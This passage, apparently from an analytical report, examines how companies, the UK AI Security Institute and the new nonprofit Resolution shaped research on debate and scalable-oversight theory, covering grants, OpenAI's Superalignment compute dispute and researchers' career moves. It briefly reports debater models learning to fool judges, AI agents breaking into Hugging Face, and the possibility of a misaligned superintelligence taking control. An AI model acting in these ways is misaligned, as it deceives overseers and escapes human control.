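None of these promises obliges a company to use the theory of oversight. In a safety case, a developer can argue that a model isn't capable of causing a disaster, or that monitoring and restrictions would contain it if it tried. A theorem about debate would become important only if both arguments failed and the developer had to show that the model can be trusted. A company could keep its promises for years without citing such a theorem, so managers have little practical reason to pay for debate theory.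 They can still choose to do so, and Google DeepMind's theorists were publishing on debate well before the company's 2025 framework.

OpenAI gave money to the institute's grant programme in February 2026. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said that developers like itself were in a unique position to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outside teams could explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". It also said it wanted to support work that would matter even if today's dominant methods stopped scaling. It expected the programme to cover fields including game theory, cryptography and computational complexity.

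OpenAI's statement suggests that where researchers work affects which questions they study. Six years after its own work on debate theory stopped, OpenAI was funding a government programme to support the same kind of mathematics. A company explaining a donation has reason to praise independent research, so the statement may not describe how OpenAI assigns its staff, but it is consistent with the publication record.

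### The change of name

The British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech. From the announcement alone, readers might have expected abstract work on alignment to suffer.

The institute's public alignment work grew after it changed its name. The agenda and the debate safety case appeared three months later, and the grant programme opened in July. The new name did affect the institute's vocabulary. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave applicants two challenges. The first was how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that pose risks to "our collective security". The second was how to design systems that don't attempt such actions, which is how researchers had described the alignment problem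 for years.

Debate theory fitted less naturally into the wider programme. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Misaligned models come under autonomous systems. The institute hoped to have an effect by informing governments, developing international protocols, and testing models for the companies that make them. A theorem about prover-estimator debate can contribute to the protocols or the testing only indirectly and after a long time.

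The dates show only that the name change didn't stop the work. The security label may have protected the theorists, since a system that escapes human control is easy to describe as a threat to national security. But the team may have planned the agenda before the change, and would probably have written much the same mathematics without it.

### The Alignment Project

The grant programme, called the Alignment Project, carried out the fourth step of the agenda on a much larger scale. It opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.) With the programme, a government body that had not run an alignment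 fund on this scale before became one of the largest funders of alignment research.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* said the aim was to expand the "scale and diversity of ideas", and invited applications from researchers who had never considered the topic. Projects could receive £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing resources and advice from the institute's staff. Companies could also apply, but might receive venture capital in return for a share of the business.

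According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. By February 2026 its budget had grown to £27 million and it had chosen 60 projects, so the average project could receive about £450,000.

AI developers provided a good part of the money. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were partners from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million added since the launch. The other partners included British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, philanthropists and venture capital funds. Google DeepMind, which employed more debate theorists than any other company, is not listed as a partner but has a separate research agreement with UK AISI.

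In February, the institute announced that it would open a second round in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The institute's chief scientist had left by then, but the notice gave no reason for the change. For mathematicians who moved into the subject because of the first round, public funding may be no more reliable than a company's interest.

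### Who chose the projects

According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, applicants first sent a short proposal, with up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. Reviewers judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor". An assessment panel then reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria.

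The sponsors came from the institute and also reviewed the short proposals. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that they could not sit on the later panel, so that nobody would argue for a project they had helped to write. This rule is sensible, but most applications never reached the panel. The institute cut more than 800 applications to 101 in the first stage, and the panel and board then cut those to 60. The institute's own researchers judged the first stage, which rejected at least 87% of applications, and the published timetable gave them only about a week to do it.

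OpenAI said that its money did not influence the choice of projects and only allowed the programme to support more of them. This is plausible because the company's gift became public the day before the institute announced the winners, long after applications had closed. The same claim would be harder to make about the original partners, since the rules allowed every funder to apply its own criteria. The institute hasn't said in these documents which funders did so, or which projects each funder paid for.

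A board of outside experts advised on the programme's direction. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* says that the board led the programme, but in the institute's account of the process, board members have no vote on individual grants. The advisers listed by UK AISI include Shafi Goldwasser, whose work on proof systems had been borrowed by debate theorists, and Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University. Both praised the programme's search for provable guarantees. The others are Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, the cognitive scientist Marcelo Mattar, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind (marked "TBC"), and the machine learning professors Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter.

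Two of these people have ties that raise questions about independence. LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, won one of the grants. The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and Bengio may well have had no part in the decision. Kolter is listed as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, with no mention that he joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Neither fact suggests anything improper happened. In a small field, the people best able to advise a funder often have ties to its applicants or donors.

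### Terms for grantees

Some applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish. The institute answered that any restrictions would be decided case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project, and that applicants should check the requirements with their funder before publishing. Projects with venture capital might have to protect commercial information. The grantees at MIT were able to publish alternatives to debate.

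Grantees own what they produce but must give the programme a free, worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. These terms matter little for a theorem, which anyone can use once it is public.

The practical terms are probably a greater burden on theorists. The institute paid grantees monthly, after the work was done, based on milestones, and reporting typically included a monthly call with the sponsor. It recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, but those in the wider programme could run for up to two years. A mathematician can promise six months of work on a problem but not a solution. Such terms favour problems that are already well defined, the kind the safety case method is supposed to produce.

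### Whether the money widened the field

The programme clearly brought in new people, including four whose projects have little to do with debate. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT, received a grant to study how rules and incentives could control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose results should be easier to predict because it follows a known probability distribution.

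LawZero's project is closer to the theory of oversight. One component of its system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to be as little like an agent as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives anyone. The system resembles a prover-verifier game but comes from a research programme that Bengio began independently of the institute.

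The institute described only these three projects at length, and it may have picked them to show variety. The February announcement doesn't divide the £27 million by subject, but the two funded papers from MIT show that some of it went to oversight theory. The programme's breadth suggests that projects on debate, interactive proofs and related subjects would be a minority even if all of them were counted.

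The institute had a lot of influence over what applicants proposed. It wrote the list of priority areas and made relevance to the programme's objectives the first criterion. Its researchers carried out the first round of selection, which rejected the most applicants, then worked for weeks with those who remained. An economist new to alignment would have learned from these researchers which problems were important and how to describe them. The final proposal could closely match the institute's view of the field even if it was the applicant's own work.

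The results may show some sign of this. In May 2025, the alignment team suggested a way to deal with shared human errors. A protocol would assume that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions, check whether that many errors could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. Fourteen months later, Chen and colleagues published their protocols for ε-robust computations, which depend on a very similar condition. A theorist with a grant from the institute had therefore used an assumption much like one the institute had recently recommended, in order to do without the institute's favourite method. The two conditions could easily have arisen separately, because computer scientists have long studied computations that tolerate errors, and a verifier who makes random spot checks needs some condition like this one.

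The charge that the programme spread one agenda is therefore too strong for the 60 projects as a whole. It is more plausible for oversight theory, where the institute's researchers had formed strong opinions over several years about which assumptions were acceptable. In that field, the programme seems to have added more new people and methods than new questions.

A single agenda also has advantages. In 2025 the team complained that alignment researchers chose their problems without regard to one another, and leaving every choice to grantees would not have addressed that. But a mistake in the safety case would affect everyone who works on a problem taken from it. If human judgement turns out to be nothing like an oracle, for instance, much of the funded theory would lose its relevance at the same time.

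### What official documents leave out

The institute says in its general agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because its work is sensitive. The withheld material probably concerns weapons and cyberattacks more than complexity theory, but outsiders can't be sure. Companies don't have to publish their internal research priorities. A company's plan may mention debate without showing how many people work on it or how much the work matters to managers.

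Public documents also tend to record decisions after the arguments are over. The institute's agenda gives good reasons for starting with honesty and debate, but its chief scientist had invented the debate method seven years earlier. The published text would look much the same whether he and his colleagues had compared debate with other methods and judged it the best, or had begun with it and written the reasons afterwards.

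Researchers could answer some of these questions from the grant programme's records. The programme rejected more than 700 applicants, and the institute did not give individual feedback to those who failed at the first stage. If many of them had proposed ways of overseeing AI that didn't fit the priority areas, the programme narrowed the field more than its list of winners suggests. The 101 shortlisted teams each wrote one proposal before meeting their sponsor and another about four weeks later. Comparing the two would show how much the institute changed their plans.

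## What researchers said and did when they changed employer

When researchers leave an organisation, outsiders can compare their work before and after the move, and the researchers often speak more freely than they did as employees. Their accounts can be biased, though, because people who resign in anger may want to make the old employer look bad, and people who start a new organisation have to persuade funders that it is needed.

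### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it wanted to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and it promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount". Most of his earlier alignment group joined the team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). One of that group's three aims had been to train AI systems to help people evaluate AI, so the new team took over OpenAI's work on scalable oversight.

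Ten months later, Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received close to 20%. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds.

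OpenAI's promise was so vague that a breach would be hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. OpenAI had also said it expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work toward the promise.

The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had in July 2023. If that was 100 units and the company's total doubled every year, a team with 20 units throughout would have had 20% of the total in the first year but 2.5% in the fourth. With 5 units a year, its share would have fallen from 5% to about 0.6%.

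A later figure for the team's share of compute, 1–2%, comes from daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation. That would fit the reading in which most of the computing power was to come in the fourth year, but OpenAI closed the team in the first.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team, which was the largest oversight project at any AI company, began having trouble getting compute. Five said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. The sources also said that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute.

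When he resigned, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him, said safety work had to keep up with each new model, and called for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn understood this as a plan to put much more effort into testing models in development than into theory about how to make future models safe. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions about the missing compute.

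The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about this clause, and that the company had never enforced it and was changing its paperwork. Because of the clause, other former employees' silence is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

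The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* offers a less sinister explanation, which is that OpenAI's managers may have cut the team's resources because they thought it exaggerated the danger. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor, argued that such groups drive themselves to ever more extreme beliefs until their employers push them aside. But The Decoder points out that John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who took over Leike's role, thought human-level AI might be only two or three years away and was open to slowing down if it came early.

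OpenAI moved the team's work into its general safety research. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had brought the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them separate. Some of the work survived, since OpenAI later published the team's experiment with prover-verifier games. Leike continued to work on the subject at Anthropic, where he went on to lead the Alignment Science team.

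The episode is good evidence that a company can promise resources for safety research and then withhold them. It is less informative about theory, because OpenAI's work on debate theory had stopped in 2020, three years before the promise, and had never needed many chips. Altman and Brockman's preference for testing is more relevant to theory, because a theorist at OpenAI would have had to justify her work to managers who preferred testing.

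### Irving's reasons for moving, in 2024 and 2026

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind in December 2023 and joined UK AISI in April 2024. He said that year that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help developers coordinate. He thought he could achieve more at the institute than on a company's safety team, because so few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. He had asked many people for advice, and all but one recommended the institute.

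Irving also admitted to some discomfort with his previous work, because safety research inside a company makes AI safer but also speeds up AI progress. He still thought the benefits were greater in many cases, but he had found these arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

In May 2026, as he prepared to leave the institute, Irving described his earlier thinking differently in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026). He wrote that he had seen the move to government as setting aside technical safety research. He had assumed that most of the research he wanted to do fitted better inside a company, which had the newest models and the computing power to run large experiments, but he now called this "a bad take".

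Irving still thinks some research is easiest inside a company, such as reinforcement learning at full scale or work that requires full access to a frontier model's internals. But he complains that people who find this research easy to do come to think it is the research that matters. He says this, along with cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink", keeps companies to a fairly narrow range of safety strategies.

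His 2024 post partly fits this account. He contrasts direct technical work on safety with the policy-driven work he was by then doing at the institute, but doesn't say that safety research belongs in companies. The main evidence that he held the belief he now calls a mistake is therefore his own recollection.

Irving had an interest in saying this, since he was about to found an independent research organisation and would need staff and money, but other parts of the same post helped him less. He called UK AISI his favourite job to date, urged experienced researchers to apply to replace him, and conceded that none of his new organisation's research bets was very likely to work by itself. He also said he was leaving for family reasons. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said it was better for his partner to be back in the United States, and that the San Francisco Bay Area and London were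 the two places where he could do his work. His departure is therefore poor evidence that a government body had become a bad place for theory.

He gave specific examples of what he could do in government. In his first days, the institute asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. He told 80,000 Hours that governments sometimes listen only to other governments, so the findings of nonprofits such as METR got a better hearing abroad when the institute presented them alongside its own. He had found the institute slightly less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, although it became more so as it grew. (His interviewer, Tom Reed, had also worked there.)

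The job did change how he spent his time. At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases. By the end, alignment took up about 20%, and he spent the rest advising teams across the institute. Working in government had drawn one of the inventors of debate away from the subject, even as the alignment team under him published its agenda and gave out grants, though a promotion at a company might have had the same effect.

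Some of Irving's disagreements with company researchers long predate these moves. He told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 about what happens when a well-behaved model becomes more capable. Amodei expected the good behaviour to carry over, but Irving expected something to change once models passed human ability, because none of the training data would cover that situation.

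Irving's experience at DeepMind made him more doubtful. The chatbot Sparrow had learned to avoid racism when it answered factual questions, but after the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Reed objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but he thought companies were relying on this too heavily.

He suggested there may be an "evaporative cooling effect", in which people who trust models to generalise well stay at companies and the doubters leave. If he is right, companies could end up with a narrow range of opinion without changing anyone's mind. This would make it even harder to separate the influence of employers from the influence of individuals, because people's opinions would partly decide where they worked.

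### A new organisation for theory

Irving and his co-founders launched their nonprofit as Sequent in June 2026 and renamed it Resolution two weeks later. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a former colleague had started a company called Sequent about a month before them.

Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came to Resolution with Irving from UK AISI's alignment team. The other founders were Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training. Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. The founders wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution had nearly 30 staff after its first couple of months and had merged with Timaeus.

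In their launch post, Resolution's founders listed five research areas:

- Scalable oversight, including debate and amplification.
- Learning theory, which studies what training teaches a network and when.
- Heuristic arguments, the Alignment Research Center's approach to reasoning about networks without full proofs.
- Game theory, including the design of rules and incentives.
- Personas, the bundles of related traits that models pick up from human writing.

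Irving's list in the interview also included complexity theory, agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) and philosophy.

The founders expect each area to fill gaps in the others. They think debate is useless if the game has a safe equilibrium that training can't reach. Researchers who study learning might be able to say which equilibria training does reach. Lechner and colleagues made a similar complaint about debate theory from universities, and the institute's safety case had left the same question open. At Resolution, specialists in learning and in debate can work on it together.

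The founders also plan to automate much of the research. Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a model's proofs can be checked. His team at UK AISI had mostly tried to bring more people into the field, and he described the new plan as "pivoting more to the machines".

The new employer may partly explain this change, since a government programme is well suited to giving grants and a nonprofit can spend its money on computing. AI models had also become much better at programming and mathematics since the institute planned its grants. The employer, the tools and the budget all changed within about a year, so this before-and-after comparison can't show which mattered most.

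The budget certainly changed. Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $108 million is a base amount and $52 million depends on hiring and the organisation's computing needs. Confirmation came only six weeks after the first conversation. Even with part of it conditional, the grant is about thirteen times Transformer's estimate of the same funder's spending on all technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before July 2025.

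### Freedom to raise the alarm

One of the founders' two arguments for staying outside the companies was that they might need to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles to alignment. Irving later said he had put this badly in the launch post, where it sounded like a last resort. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles all the time and celebrate them as much as successes, as complexity theorists already do. Some of the best-known results in complexity theory, including one about relativization, show why whole families of methods can't settle whether P equals NP.

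Companies have also let researchers publish the technical obstacles they found. OpenAI researchers described obfuscated arguments while they worked there, and Google DeepMind researchers reported that their debaters learned to fool the judge. Publishing criticism of an employer's conduct seems much harder for current employees. Leike made his complaint about OpenAI's priorities only after he resigned.

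In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz claims that AI companies discourage current employees from speaking about the risk of human extinction. He says they do so mainly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. His evidence is that most people who give interviews on the subject are former employees. This is suggestive, but less worried employees may also be more likely to stay.

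At least one senior person at an AI company agrees with Resolution. In issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote that organisations like this could help improve alignment and still have the independence to raise the alarm if companies did something dangerous. He also repeated, without disputing it, the founders' criticism that most companies' methods are "essentially reactive". He risked little by supporting Resolution, because it had not yet criticised Anthropic. Still, he didn't claim that researchers inside companies could do the same job.

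Resolution may have a smaller audience because it is independent. If Irving is right that some governments listen only to other governments, he lost an important way to reach them when he left the institute, although he kept an advisory role there. However, he told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development was "now", if not earlier, which a serving government scientist would probably have found harder to say in public.

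### The pull to uniformity

The founders also argued that safety research at AI companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They accept that a company might hire a theorist and promise her freedom, but they think urgent problems with current models would gradually take over her time.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies do hardly any theory. He thinks this is because experiments have worked so well for them. For decades, people in machine learning have succeeded by trying things and keeping what worked, so they find it hard to believe that the same approach could fail once models pass human ability. He said that companies used to be somewhat dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but still don't. This is a little harsh on Google DeepMind, whose employees were still publishing theorems about debate in 2026, though very few of them did.

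Leike gives the best defence of the companies' approach. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step, because each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last and they can learn from their mistakes. If that continues, experiments on the latest model are a good guide to the next one, and the best place to run them is the company that built the latest model.

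Irving replies that this works better for capabilities than for alignment. A developer that accidentally trains a weak model will notice and try again, but if a superintelligent model is misaligned and takes control, the developer may not get a second attempt. He and Leike disagree mainly about whether danger will increase gradually enough for developers to correct their mistakes, and knowing where someone works doesn't settle that question.

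Some researchers outside the companies are also optimistic about current methods. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the nonprofits FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his safety job because he no longer saw any point in speculative alignment research. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British government agency ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Both men reached opinions much like Leike's outside the companies, so their employers can't have imposed them.

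Irving argues that one more safety researcher adds less at a company than in a government or nonprofit, because companies already employ many of them. If one leaves, colleagues will probably take over some of the work. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers often neglect this because each thinks their own project is unique. He also thought it would probably be bad if everyone left. The argument is weaker for theorists than for experimenters, because companies have so few theorists. If Jonah Brown-Cohen left Google DeepMind, probably no one there would take over his proofs.

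Resolution's founders acknowledge that the same narrowing could happen to them. They plan to give several research directors a lot of freedom over topics and hiring, but the directors will all report to Irving. The founders also expect superintelligence within a few years, which could push them towards whatever seems most urgent. Reed asked Irving whether he would put everything into a single approach if time ran short. Irving said he wouldn't, because extra spending on one approach brings diminishing returns. He added that even a week before the first superintelligent model, people will probably still disagree about how much time is left.

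The merger has also reduced the number of independent organisations by one. Timaeus had its own leaders and research programme for three years, and its founders now share a budget and a chief scientist with the debate theorists. This should help them exchange ideas quickly, but a bad decision by Resolution about what matters could now affect both groups.

### One funder and other companies' models

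Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder. It also supports several people who wrote debate papers outside companies, including Jiawei Li, Vinayak Pathak and the team at Palaestra Research. Much of the independent work on oversight would therefore be at risk if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results. It is meant to pass part of the grant on to other researchers, who may then be less willing to criticise Resolution.

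According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind the funder Coefficient Giving, gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. They have no stake in OpenAI. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake, later worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest. They can no longer personally profit from the stake, but their philanthropy will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

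This problem is likely to grow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. Resolution's founders also expect large donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Much of the money for independent research would then come from the success of the companies that research is meant to be independent of.

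None of this proves that donors will interfere. Stan notes that Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, which investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A nonprofit with this funder can evidently examine an AI company's failures, though investigating Anthropic would be a harder test of whether donors interfere.

Resolution needs companies' models, which gives the companies a more direct kind of influence over it. It wants to be free to criticise them, but it also needs to stay on good terms with them. The founders expect companies to keep some of their best models from the public for long periods. Companies may share these models only with organisations that have invested in good security, or may need someone else's permission to share them at all. The advertisement in *Open Thread 445* sought an operations chief whose duties would include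 building stronger partnerships with frontier companies.

The dependence is limited, since several companies sell capable models and Resolution does not plan to train large ones itself. Irving says some research on personas already uses small models that anyone can download.

### Why so few independent groups came earlier

Irving says that he and others like him had overestimated how much safety research needed a company's models. This probably explains some career choices, including his own in 2024, but not why existing independent theorists chose problems other than debate.

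Resolution's founders say nonprofits had far less capital than AI companies, and that no theory group had yet managed to influence how companies train their largest models. Small teams couldn't afford the engineering this requires. The founders also argue that automated theory became realistic only when coding agents improved in late 2025 and models began to make progress on research mathematics. These are good reasons for a large organisation to start in 2026, but they explain less convincingly why nobody started a small one in 2021, when a debate theorist needed little more than a salary.

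Experienced people may have been scarcer than money. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) describes Mowshowitz's work advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports nonprofits in this area and others. In 2021 he struggled to find applications worth funding. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. His experience covers nonprofits in general, but it suggests that someone with a good proposal for an oversight group could have got funding in 2021.

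Resolution's founders also say that a shortage of experienced researchers to lead new organisations limits what funders can do with their money. They admit that they may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people. They do not plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, so the next generation of founders will have to train elsewhere. Irving, Christiano and Barnes all learned the subject at OpenAI. In the early years, companies may have employed most of the potential founders simply because they had trained them.

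Resolution is no longer the only organization working in this area. The nonprofit RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, brings together researchers from cryptography and other fields. They want to define safety precisely, design systems with provable guarantees, and find out which guarantees are impossible. RESI's approach resembles that of the MIT theorists who proposed alternatives to debate, but its goals are much broader than oversight.

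### What remains at UK AISI and Google DeepMind

UK AISI's alignment team lost much of its leadership in 2026. Resolution's founders said that more of the team's researchers would join the new organisation besides Irving, Pfau and Holness-Tofts, but didn't say how many. Irving was still looking for a successor when he wrote his reflections in May. He told 80,000 Hours that the institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior staff than senior researchers.

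The institute still has plenty to do without its theorists. When Reed asked what it should work on in the years before superintelligence, Irving named tests for dangerous capabilities, protection against misuse and loss of control, and advice on policy, but didn't mention the theory of debate. Researchers funded by the institute's existing grants may keep producing theory for a while, but most of the people who chose its topics now work in Berkeley or are likely to move there.

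Brown-Cohen and Piliouras stayed at Google DeepMind after Irving left, so the company kept more of its work on debate theory than the institute seems likely to keep. But DeepMind's work depends on one or two people, and their newest collaborators are at universities.
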